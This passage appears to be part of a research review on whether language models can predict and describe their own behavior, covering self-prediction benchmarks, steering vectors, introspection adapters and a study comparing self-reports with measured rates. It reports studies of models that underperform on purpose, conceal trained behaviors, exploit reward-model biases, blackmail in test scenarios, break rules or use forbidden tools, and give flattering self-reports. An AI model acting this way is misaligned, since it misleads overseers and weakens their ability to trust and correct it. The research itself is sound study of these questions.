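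For the cross-prediction test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about themselves, and separate copies on the same number about the other model. On well over a thousand new questions about each model, the copies trained on the other model did as well as the self-trained ones. All of them came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that read the same conversations without training on the task. This suggests that training had mainly taught the small models to read a conversation as a capable outsider does. If so, they were applying a theory of how language models behave, improved by examples, rather than simulating themselves.

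Karvonen and colleagues used the same two models as Li's group and don't know why their results differ. They suggest that privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears only in some settings. They also suggest that a wide range of behavior takes longer to learn, because a model may have to learn its target's general tendencies, which an outsider can learn too, before it starts using private information.

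The length of the replies may also matter. A hinted question has a one-letter answer, which a model could compute in a single forward pass. Gemma's mistake appeared midway through a long explanation of a 50-line program. To predict the effect of new variable names by simulation, Gemma would have had to work through much of that explanation internally. If latent simulation works only a word or two ahead, Li's test should detect it but Karvonen's should not. Such a limit would fit Binder's failures with long responses, but not the sycophancy test, where even short answers gave no advantage. No one has yet varied the length of the replies while keeping the questions otherwise the same.

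### Predicting words without special training

In March 2026, Naphade and colleagues published Introspect-Bench, a benchmark that tests self-prediction in models not trained for it. In one task, a model reads a creative writing prompt and has to name the k-th word it would write, without reasoning first. The main description allows k up to 10, but the detailed settings list only the first three words. Scores ranged from 38.2 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

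Across all the tasks in the benchmark, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. However, the comparison has weaker controls than Binder's. The other models received no examples of the target's behavior, so they had less information than an outsider who had studied the target. The researchers also didn't control for similarity between models. A model that just named the word most natural to it could produce the same result, because it would predict itself well and other models less well. Two of the four tasks don't require a prediction. In one, the model guesses which prompt produced a text, and in the other it guesses a word from clues it wrote itself.

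A small training experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned labels. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, a question that had not appeared in training. It had become better at naming the right labels. General knowledge of how AI assistants write couldn't have helped, because the labels were arbitrary.

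The first-word result is easy to explain without self-prediction. The model had learned to produce a certain label for a certain question, and may have produced the same label when the question appeared inside a longer one. Binder and colleagues asked about properties of a response to rule out this shortcut. The second-word result is more informative because the model has to give that word without writing the first. But the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 possible labels, which made a correct answer much easier.

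### Predicting the result of one's own reasoning

In the most ambitious task in Introspect-Bench, a model must predict a choice that it would reach only after long reasoning. The researchers generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three other language models disagreed most. They first had the model reason through each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options. Then they asked it to predict, without reasoning, the probabilities it would reach by reasoning. They also asked the model to answer the dilemma immediately, and they call this the "gut" answer.

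The gut answer is needed for comparison because a model might choose the same option with or without reasoning. It could then predict its reasoned answer by reporting its gut answer. The prediction shows that the model can anticipate the result of its reasoning only if it is closer to the reasoned answer than the gut answer is.

The researchers measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move further apart. If p is the probability of an option after reasoning and q is the probability being compared with it, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the two options. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80 percent after reasoning and 50 percent in its gut answer, and predicts that it will give 70 percent after reasoning. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.19 for the gut answer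 and 0.03 for the prediction, so the prediction is closer.

GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its gut answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has latent access to decisions it would normally reach only through long reasoning. This would go well beyond the results in *Looking Inward*, where models failed on questions about long responses.

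The difference in wording between the prompts leaves room for other explanations. For the gut answer, the model is asked only for probabilities, but for the prediction, it is told that it is about to reason step by step and should consider its specific biases and tendencies as an AI model. This could lead it to use an abstract self-model, or general knowledge of how AI assistants resolve dilemmas. For instance, knowledge that assistants tend to favor honesty after thinking a problem through could improve the prediction without any simulation of the reasoning.

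One useful control would be to show another model examples of GPT-5.2's reasoned choices, then ask it the same question about GPT-5.2. Another would be to ask GPT-5.2 how a careful person would answer the dilemma. If that answer came just as close to the reasoned choice, the improvement would have little to do with GPT-5.2's knowledge of itself.

The researchers also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B. They used the logit lens to compare how strongly the model favored one option over the other at each layer under the two prompts. In the example they show, these preferences separated at layer 60, and they then examined attention in that layer. Attention lets the computation at one token draw on information from earlier tokens, and it gives each of those tokens a weight. These weights were spread more evenly over the prompt when the model was predicting its reasoned choice than when it was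 giving its gut answer. The researchers call this "attention diffusion" and found it consistently across the dilemmas.

To test whether this difference in attention affected the answer, they replaced the attention pattern of the gut run with the one from the prediction run. This reproduced 23.9 percent of the shift between the two answers in their example. Attention in layer 60 therefore contributes to the shift, but about three-quarters of the shift in that example has some other source. The broader spread of attention may be partly due to prompt length, since the prompt asking for a prediction gives the model more tokens to attend to.

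Even if attention diffusion explained the whole shift, it would not be evidence of simulation. The researchers conjecture that spreading its attention leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would if it were reasoning step by step. Such a model would answer the dilemma more carefully, and its answer could match the choice it reaches after reasoning even if it had computed nothing about its own future behavior.

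## How language models come to describe their own tendencies

A tendency to take risks shows only across many choices, so a model can't discover it by working out a single answer in advance. Yet some models can name such a tendency after training only on examples of choices.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed reward. The examples covered many invented scenarios and always favored the same kind of option, but never labeled it as risky or safe. The researchers then asked a model trained on risky choices to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

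The model couldn't have repeated a description of itself, because its training examples contained none, and the conversation didn't show it any of its earlier choices. General knowledge of AI assistants doesn't explain the result either, because it would have led every model to the same answer, but models trained on safe choices described themselves as risk-averse.

Betley's team found similar self-descriptions in models trained to write code with security flaws and models trained on a word game. In the game, the model tries to get the user to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing its aim. Afterward, the model could often name the word it had been steering people toward.

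In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) offer two explanations for the risk result. The models may have some access to their new tendency, or the training that made them take risks may also have made them call themselves risk-seeking. The group then tested whether models could report something much more detailed than a single trait.

### Preferences that no one could guess

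Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make decisions for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each character's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and chose the option with the higher score w₁o₁ + … + w₅o₅, where the o's are the option's attribute values and the w's are the weights.

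Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and two condos differ only on these attributes. The first rates 1 on both, so it scores 80 − 40 = 40. The second rates 0.6 on height and 0 on area, so it scores 48, and Macbeth chooses it. Most people would want the larger condo, so common sense doesn't help guess his preferences.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. From 5,000 new choices, they estimated the weights each model had learned, which correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a decision and report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. These reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations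 were 0.10 and −0.01, respectively.

A second round of training gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters. Their reports about the other half then became more accurate, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 between reported and actual weights. The highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

The second round also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Generic knowledge is harder to rule out here, because a model can use information about what most people want from a breakfast cereal both to choose one and to report the weights. None of the three experiments compared the models with an outsider trained on the same choices.

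### Monitoring a decision or recalling a fact

A model that simulated one of Macbeth's decisions would learn which condo he chooses but little about the weight he gives each of the five attributes. To report those weights, it could monitor how much each attribute counts while the decision is under way. It could also retrieve a fact it had learned during training, such as "Macbeth dislikes large condos".

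Singh and colleagues consider this the best-controlled positive result of its kind, but they think the models may be retrieving facts, since fine-tuning could have updated their stored knowledge of their preferences. Plunkett and colleagues are also agnostic about whether the models introspect. Asking for choices and reports in separate conversations stops a model from inferring its preferences from its earlier choices, but it doesn't rule out retrieval. The improvement on new characters doesn't rule it out either, because practice could improve retrieval as well as monitoring.

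The two explanations lead to different predictions when a model's choices depart from the examples it learned from. Suppose the examples reflect a weight of −40 for floor area, but the model chooses as if the weight were −10. If it monitors its decisions, it should report a weight near −10, but if it infers the weight from the examples, its report could be closer to −40. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a model's explanations of single answers and found that they mostly followed its current behavior. No one has reported such a comparison for preference weights.

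It is also unclear how far these reports are about the model. The model makes Macbeth's choices, so his weights are part of its policy, but they are also facts about Macbeth that someone else could learn by studying enough of his choices. Singh and colleagues note that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the researchers did. The model has privileged access only compared with an observer who can't sample its choices.

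### One vector for acts and words

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simpler way for a model to end up with a correct self-description. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on Betley's risky or safe choices. They used a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original network stays unchanged. If part of a layer turns an input x into Wx, the adapter changes the result to Wx + cBAx, where A and B are small matrices and c is a constant.

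The smallest adapter has rank 1, which means that A turns x into a single number and B is a single vector. The adapter can only add that one vector to the activations, in an amount that depends on the input. Wang's adapter had rank 64, so it could have added vectors in different directions for different texts. To see whether it did, the researchers recorded what it added while the model read a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along the same line.

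The researchers then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a single vector added to the model's activations at one layer. They trained it only on choices, but the model with the vector described its own attitude to risk at least as well as the model with the adapter.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses these representations in many of its computations. On their account, training on risky choices strengthens the representation of risk, which also affects how the model answers questions about itself. They found some direct evidence for this by using the logit lens on a vector from an adapter trained on safe choices. The top words included "cautious" and "lowering".

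In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended these experiments to insecure code and the word game. They compared a rank-32 adapter on every layer with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, and then with single vectors. The table gives the share of answers in which the model correctly described what it had learned.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
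|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One vector taken from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| One vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A very small change worked nearly as well as a large one, except in the word game, where the large adapter still did better. These scores cover only self-descriptions. Wang's experiment, in which the researchers trained the vector to produce the choices, is better evidence that one vector can also change behavior.

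The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. Adding the risk vector led to correct descriptions of insecure code only about 20 percent of the time, and the code vector worked even less well for risk. If fine-tuning had switched on a general ability to describe oneself, we would expect the vectors to be more similar.

One change could affect both what an agent does and what it says about itself. Suppose a drug makes risk more attractive to Ana. She starts accepting more bets, and when someone asks whether she prefers risk or safety, she says "risk" because it sounds better. She hasn't imagined any bets or consulted a belief about her character. Similarly, a vector that strengthens the concept of risk could change a model's choices and its self-description without either one depending on the other.

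*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets Wang's result differently, as a sign that awareness of a learned tendency is at least partly introspective. That may be right, but some of the questions are so simple that a model could answer them correctly without any introspection. For example, one of Bozoukov's questions is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", with a one-word answer required, so a vector that makes the word "risk" more likely would be enough to produce the correct answer.

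A vector that produces a behavior doesn't always produce a correct description of it. Betley's team trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and found that the models could report having such a hidden condition. Wang's models learned the conditional behavior almost perfectly, whether through an adapter or a single vector, but they reported it less accurately than the original model did.

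### When acts and words separate

What a model says about itself can differ from what it does, even for a trait as simple as risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied four open models without fine-tuning them on risky choices. They added various vectors while the models answered personality and risk questionnaires, then added the same vectors while the models played two games. In one game the player decides how many cards to flip, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon. In both games, going further increases the reward and the risk of loss.

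Vectors from descriptions of people's personalities, including those of risk-takers, changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests but their play in none of 40. Vectors based on the models' own choices in a game changed their play in all 16 tests and had little effect on their self-descriptions. Vectors from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" affected both, but about two-thirds of their effect on play disappeared when the researchers removed components related to wording, quantities and answer format.

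Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed how a model played with one that changed its self-description in the opposite direction. The combination could make the model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. Play and self-description moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model.

This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that one vector produced both. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model. The range of choices may matter too. Wang's vector had to work in many different scenarios, so it was more likely to capture a general concept of risk. Kocielnik's choice vectors each came from one game and kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game, so they may capture little more than "flip more cards". Training a vector on the card game alone,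 then asking the model about its attitude to risk, would help separate these explanations.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tracked how models described themselves as their behavior changed and changed back. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

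The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose after the first stage and fell after the second. Across 15 versions, these ratings correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79. But in the models trained on trivia, the reversal lowered self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. This difference came mainly from the two smaller models, which called themselves harmless again while still giving harmful replies.

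The scoring may exaggerate this gap. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, but averaged the self-ratings. A model that gave one harmful reply in ten could score high on harmfulness while correctly describing itself as mostly harmless.

### Training models to report what they learned

Models describe some learned habits far less readily than they describe a taste for risk. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained models directly to describe their own behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into hundreds of versions, each with a known behavior, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the topic or playing down fire risks. Then they trained a single adapter that makes each version describe its behavior when the adapter is attached. Further training favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

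The adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training. One test used 56 models that developers had trained not to confess their concealed behaviors, such as promoting a country's political interests. An AI investigator that could make ten guesses per model identified the behavior 59 percent of the time with the adapter and 53 percent with the next-best tool. Larger models benefited more. In a family of Qwen models, the rate of correct reports on new behaviors with an adapter rose from 37.7 percent for the smallest model to 77.3 percent for the largest, while the rate without one stayed below 10 percent at every size.

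Another test used a language model trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter, the language model reported 16 of these behaviors, compared with 2 without it. But it never mentioned that they all served to get high scores.

Shenoy and colleagues also found many false reports. The adapter often attributed behaviors from its own training examples to models that didn't have them. When they tried it on two models trained to deliberately underperform on tests, 33 percent of the answers mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8 percent of answers from comparable models without this behavior. The details were usually wrong too, and often included a password like those in the training examples.

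Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested the method on versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behavior. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into its English replies, but on none for a model that switched entirely to French after a trigger. Nearly all of the second model's answers confidently described some other behavior. The perfect score on French phrases may partly reflect memorization, since that model was probably among those used to train the adapter.

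Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each model instead, using the data that taught the model its behavior. The adapter keeps the activations associated with the behavior active while the model describes itself. It averaged 66 percent across eight models, compared with 39 percent for Shenoy's adapter, and produced about half as many invented behaviors.

To check that their adapter wasn't just summarizing the training data, the researchers applied the method at five points while a model was learning to switch to French. The adapter succeeded on at most 8 percent of questions before the model had learned to switch reliably, and on more than 50 percent afterward. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports evidently depended on what the model had learned.

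Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters bring out information that a model already has. Even a single vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports in Qwen3-14B. In a version trained to add safety warnings to its sentences, the logit lens showed words related to this habit in the middle layers without any adapter, though they faded before the output. But these words needn't come from a stored description, since we would also expect them if the habit itself were partly active. The researchers don't claim that the adapters produce introspection in Binder's sense, which would require information that the training examples don't supply.

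### Is this an abstract self-model?

If Wang's explanation is right, the vector that produces the answer "I'm risk-seeking" also produces the risky choices, so it is part of the policy π. There may then be no separate store m of the kind described in the first section, even though "I'm risk-seeking" is the kind of fact an abstract self-model would contain.

Ana's belief that she is cautious can become outdated because it is separate from the process that makes her decisions. A self-description that comes directly from that process should change along with it. But Vaugrante's smaller models described themselves inaccurately after the reversal, which suggests that their self-descriptions had another source. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that models tend to fall back on standard claims learned during their original training, such as "I am helpful and harmless". These claims could be a self-model,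 but they could equally be a generic theory of AI assistants.

Plunkett's models are better candidates. They reported 500 different weights with moderate accuracy, which would be hard to explain by one vector that has the same effect in every conversation, because each weight has to be tied to a particular character and attribute. Even so, the models could be reading the weights from the same internal information that guides their choices. If researchers retrained a model to make different choices for Macbeth and it still reported his old preferences, that would be good evidence that its reports come from a separate store.

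Stored facts count as a self-model only if the model uses them to predict its behavior, but these studies mostly graded the descriptions rather than predictions based on them. A model may call itself risk-seeking and still be unable to predict whether it would accept Ana's coin flip at $150 or only at $250.

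## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

In *AgentHabit* (2026), Song, Yang and colleagues observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 habits, such as when a model asks the user questions and whether it searches the web. They could recognize a model by its habits about 90 percent of the time, by matching its profile from half of the tasks to the most similar profile from the other half. They also asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about their usual behavior. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior for 50.9 percent of the habits, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing.

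A model could beat random guessing just by describing a typical AI assistant, so this result doesn't establish self-knowledge. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published a study that addressed this by asking models the same questions about themselves and about AI agents in general.

### Predicting a rate for each situation

The study covered nine behaviors and twelve model entries from six companies. Six entries were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

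One of the nine behaviors was sycophancy. The model answered 20 exam questions in a subject such as law, and a simulated user then insisted that a different option was correct. Its sycophancy rate for that subject was the share of its correct answers that it gave up. Each subject was one condition, and the final test included 23 subjects.

Other evaluations measured knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure, and choosing, for more points, an answer the model believed was wrong. Another used invented scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. The last two rates measured how often a simulated airline agent broke the airline's rules for an insistent customer and how often it passed the customer to a human.

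The researchers described a condition and asked the model, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" show a given behavior. They scored these predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A model whose predictions are all 30 points too low can still reach a perfect correlation of 1, so the researchers separately scored how far the predictions were above or below the measured rates.

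Rates measured on 20 questions are imprecise, so even a perfect predictor's correlation with them would fall short of 1. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest achievable correlation, which they call the noise ceiling. They left out cases where a model's rates were too unreliable or never varied. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail scenarios, so there was no difference between conditions to predict.

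A model can show self-knowledge only where it behaves differently from other models. The researchers estimated this model-specific share as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The estimated share was about 0.04 for knowledge, because largely the same subjects are hard for different models, but about 0.97 for the airline agent's rule-breaking.

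### Taking "you" out of the question

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, depending on what information the models received and whom the question was about.

| Information given | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
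| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact items made predictions more accurate, but asking a model about itself gave no advantage. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, and the upper end of the researchers' confidence interval for the advantage is 0.03.

The 0.35 in the last column is partly due to averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about itself with every model's behavior, one model at a time. The answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of only 0.02.

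Models were also no better at predicting from records of their own behavior than from other models' records. When a model was given its measured rates for some conditions and predicted the rest, its predictions correlated with its behavior at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same record. Claude might be better at using such records, so the researchers had six models each make predictions from all six models' records. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model used its own record and 0.25 when it used another's.

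The generic question still described the situation with the word "you", so a model might have imagined itself in the situation and reported what it would do as a fact about AI agents. The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person. With the exact items in view, the correlation was 0.37 for the question about the model itself and 0.38 for the generic one.

The researchers also compared each model's prediction about itself with its prediction about AI agents in general. If the prediction about itself draws on self-knowledge, a model that predicts a higher rate for itself than for AI agents in general should tend to have a higher actual rate than other models in that condition. They tested this with four pairs of questions and found no reliable relationship in any of them.

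These results are strong evidence that the models' answers contain little information specific to them, but weaker evidence against self-simulation. The third-person version still showed the model the exact items, so the model could still work out its own answers even with the pronoun removed.

When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how a named model would do on particular exam questions, the predictions fit the predictor's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). They suggest that a model starts working out its own answer when it reads a question, and that this influences its prediction whichever model the prediction is about. Simulation theorists describe people predicting one another in much the same way. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from the data the researchers used to develop their methods. In the final test, models had almost no advantage in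 predicting their own exam results.

### Where self-knowledge had the best chance

Models differed most in their rule-breaking as the airline agent, so that evaluation seems the best place to look for self-knowledge. But the final test had only seven conditions, and even the models that received the exact items saw only how each conversation began. A model could know its own tendencies well and still fail to predict what an insistent customer would say over the next 40 steps. The knowledge and points evaluations don't have this problem, but the models' behavior differed little on them.

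The demographic bias evaluation avoids both difficulties. A model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and the researchers compare its approval rates for different groups. About three-quarters of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and each decision takes a single reply. When given the exact items, models predicted their own bias at 0.26, but the generic question did equally well.

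The researchers also calculated how well a model's self-predictions tracked the part of its behavior that the other models' average behavior did not explain. The correlations were small but positive, at 0.15 for demographic bias and 0.21 for sycophancy, compared with 0.12 across all nine evaluations. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from general skill at reading the items, if the other models' average did not capture something that any careful reader would notice.

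### Running the model on invented cases

Researchers can also run the simulation themselves. For each condition, Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 invent 25 scenarios from the abstract description, ran the tested model twice on each scenario, and used the resulting rate as the prediction. Like calling a copy of the model, this method runs the model's real policy, but on invented inputs.

Its predictions correlated with the measured rates at only 0.14. The policy was the right one, so the poor result must have come from the small number of runs or from invented scenarios that differed from the real ones.

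The method worked much better for the blackmail scenarios, where it reached a correlation of 0.56 and beat every other method. But the correlation fell to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 also saw the original prompts, because it copied their email inbox format but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. In the original scenario in which someone could die, some models chose the harmful action up to 85 percent of the time, but models acted well in nearly all of GPT-5.5's versions. GPT-5.5 stayed closer to the decision itself when it had only the abstract description.

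The most accurate method in the study predicted a model's behavior from the average measured behavior of the other models, which correlated with it at 0.53. A developer who wants a forecast may therefore find measurements of similar models more useful than the model's own account.

### A flattering shift

Models did predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behavior, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. The models therefore seem to favor answers that make them look good, rather than low numbers in general.

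A model's answer about itself can be more flattering than its answer about AI agents in general and still be more accurate. When asked how often they would choose a wrong answer to earn points, models gave estimates that were 2 percentage points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 too high. For using forbidden tools, self-reports were 42 percentage points too low because every model denied that it would ever do so. Estimates for AI agents in general were still 35 too low. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison of estimated rates after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than the claims they had written down in advance.

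The wording of the question may explain part of the shift. A model asked "would you" often states a policy, such as "I would not", and gives a rate of exactly zero, but it estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Models answered zero for themselves and a higher number for AI agents in general on 27 percent of the items, and did the reverse on only 3 percent.

Models denied the bad behavior more strongly when it was described more explicitly. When the researchers spelled out that a model would be choosing a wrong answer for points, the average rate at which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted it would do this fell from 75 percent to zero.

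Models might have accurate information about their own rates but not report it. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. A model reads a list of behaviors and reports only how many of them it would do. Comparing its answers with and without the sensitive behavior on the list gives an estimate for that behavior, so the model never has to report it directly. These estimates did not correlate with the models' actual behavior, so asking indirectly didn't uncover hidden self-knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they can't completely separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

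*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 24 models rated their altruism at 77.5 percent on average but acted altruistically 65.6 percent of the time. Eighteen of them overestimated themselves by more than 5 points, much as Epley and Dunning's students overestimated their own generosity. The size of the gap is uncertain because there is no obvious way to convert a questionnaire score into a rate of altruistic choices. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models would have been equally optimistic about other AI systems.

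### Larger models

It is unclear whether more capable models describe themselves more accurately. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were more accurate than the smaller models' by 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That range is too wide to rule out a useful improvement, and the result failed the equivalence test the researchers had set in advance. Across all twelve entries, models that did better on the exam questions also tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few models, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance.

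When frontier models did predict better, their answers about themselves fit smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. Turning on reasoning improved GPT-5.5's item-based predictions about itself by 0.06 and its predictions about AI agents in general by 0.26. Reasoning evidently helped it predict what an assistant would do, but may not have helped it work out how it differed from other assistants.

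### Learning to predict an answer but not a tendency

Training had greatly improved models' predictions of their own single answers in Binder's experiments, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to train self-knowledge too. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 examples using Binder's method. They then tested the models on new categories of prompts and checked whether the models had also become better at predicting how often they would show a behavior.

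| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Correlation for self-reported rates | Correlation with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 38 to 43 percent of the time, so all four models ended well above that level. Their predictions of their own tendencies hardly changed. (These correlations cover fewer evaluations than the main results, so they start from different levels.)

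A model can become much better at predicting its answer to one prompt without learning how it tends to behave across many situations, a dissociation like those psychologists look for in amnesic patients. Accuracy on single answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe its own tendencies.

The dissociation has so far appeared in only one direction. Showing that the two abilities are fully separate would also require improving a model's knowledge of its tendencies without improving its predictions of single answers. The two tests also differed in subject matter, which may explain some of the failure to transfer. The single-answer test used new prompts of the same general kind as the training examples, while the tendencies test covered quite different behaviors, such as using forbidden tools.

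### Describing a model that has changed

The researchers also trained models on their rates directly. They chose the tendency to say yes whatever the question, which varies a good deal between models. Suppose a model endorses a behavior 80 percent of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", and 60 percent of the time when it means answering "no". The 20-point difference measures its preference for saying yes.

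In training, each of four models read a few sample questions and learned to state how often it would answer "yes" to questions like them. On 40 new question categories, all four predicted their preference for "yes" much better than before training. Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95, and DeepSeek's from −0.17 to 0.72.

But the training also changed how the models answered. A model's self-descriptions and its other behavior depend on the same weights, so adjusting the weights to improve the descriptions can change the behavior too. Suppose a model says yes 60 percent of the time and learns to report "60". If the training also leads it to say yes 70 percent of the time, its new self-report is wrong. The researchers ran only one round of training. They could have measured the new rate and trained again, but that might have changed the behavior once more. They would have had to repeat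 this until they reached a fixed point, where the reported and actual rates agree.

Llama's preference for "yes" moved by 27 points on average, but Gemma's moved by only 5. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model that changes a lot may partly describe its former self. Their figures for Qwen2.5-72B fit this conclusion, since its predictions correlated at 0.95 with its original behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. Llama's published figures don't fit, at 0.74 for the original behavior and 0.93 for the new. Guo and colleagues had found that explanations can follow a model's current behavior even when the training examples described its old behavior. So training a model on a record of its behavior doesn't always leave it with an outdated self-description, but researchers have to measure the behavior again to find out whether it has.

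A model can also become easier to predict without learning anything about itself. After training, the accuracy of Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias rose by 0.41. But training had also made Gemma more typical, so the other models' average behavior predicted it better too, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves 0.29 that may reflect self-knowledge. The other three models had smaller gains of the same kind, between 0.07 and 0.14, and there was no consistent gain for knowledge or sycophancy. Rate training may therefore teach a model something about itself, but only in a narrow area.

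### Why a tendency might be harder to learn

Blandfort and Pawar's untested explanation is that a forward pass contains the single answer it produces but not a rate across hundreds of situations. Training could therefore only link a type of question to a memorized number, which helps little with other types.

This would explain why the models quickly learned to predict single answers, and why rate training helped only in narrow areas. But the claim seems too strong for simple traits. Wang and colleagues had found that one vector, added to the activations in every forward pass, could make a model both choose risky options and describe itself as risk-seeking. Although a forward pass can't contain the exact share of risky choices, it can contain something that makes them more likely, and a model might use this to estimate the rate.

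The researchers suggest several tests of their explanation:

- A model could see all the items for a condition at once and estimate its overall rate, or predict its response to each item separately and let the researchers average the predictions. If the separate predictions gave a better estimate, the difficulty would lie in combining many cases.
- A model could write out its answer to an item before making a prediction. An improvement would suggest that it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unless told to.
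- Researchers could test models trained on single answers and models trained on rates on both kinds of question. If the explanation is right, neither kind of training should help with the other kind of question. This would also supply the missing direction of the dissociation, and could remove the difference in subject matter.
- In a model with public weights, a linear probe could look for the model's own rates in its activations while it answers. If the probe found them, the information would be present even though the model failed to report it.

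### When stated preferences do predict behavior
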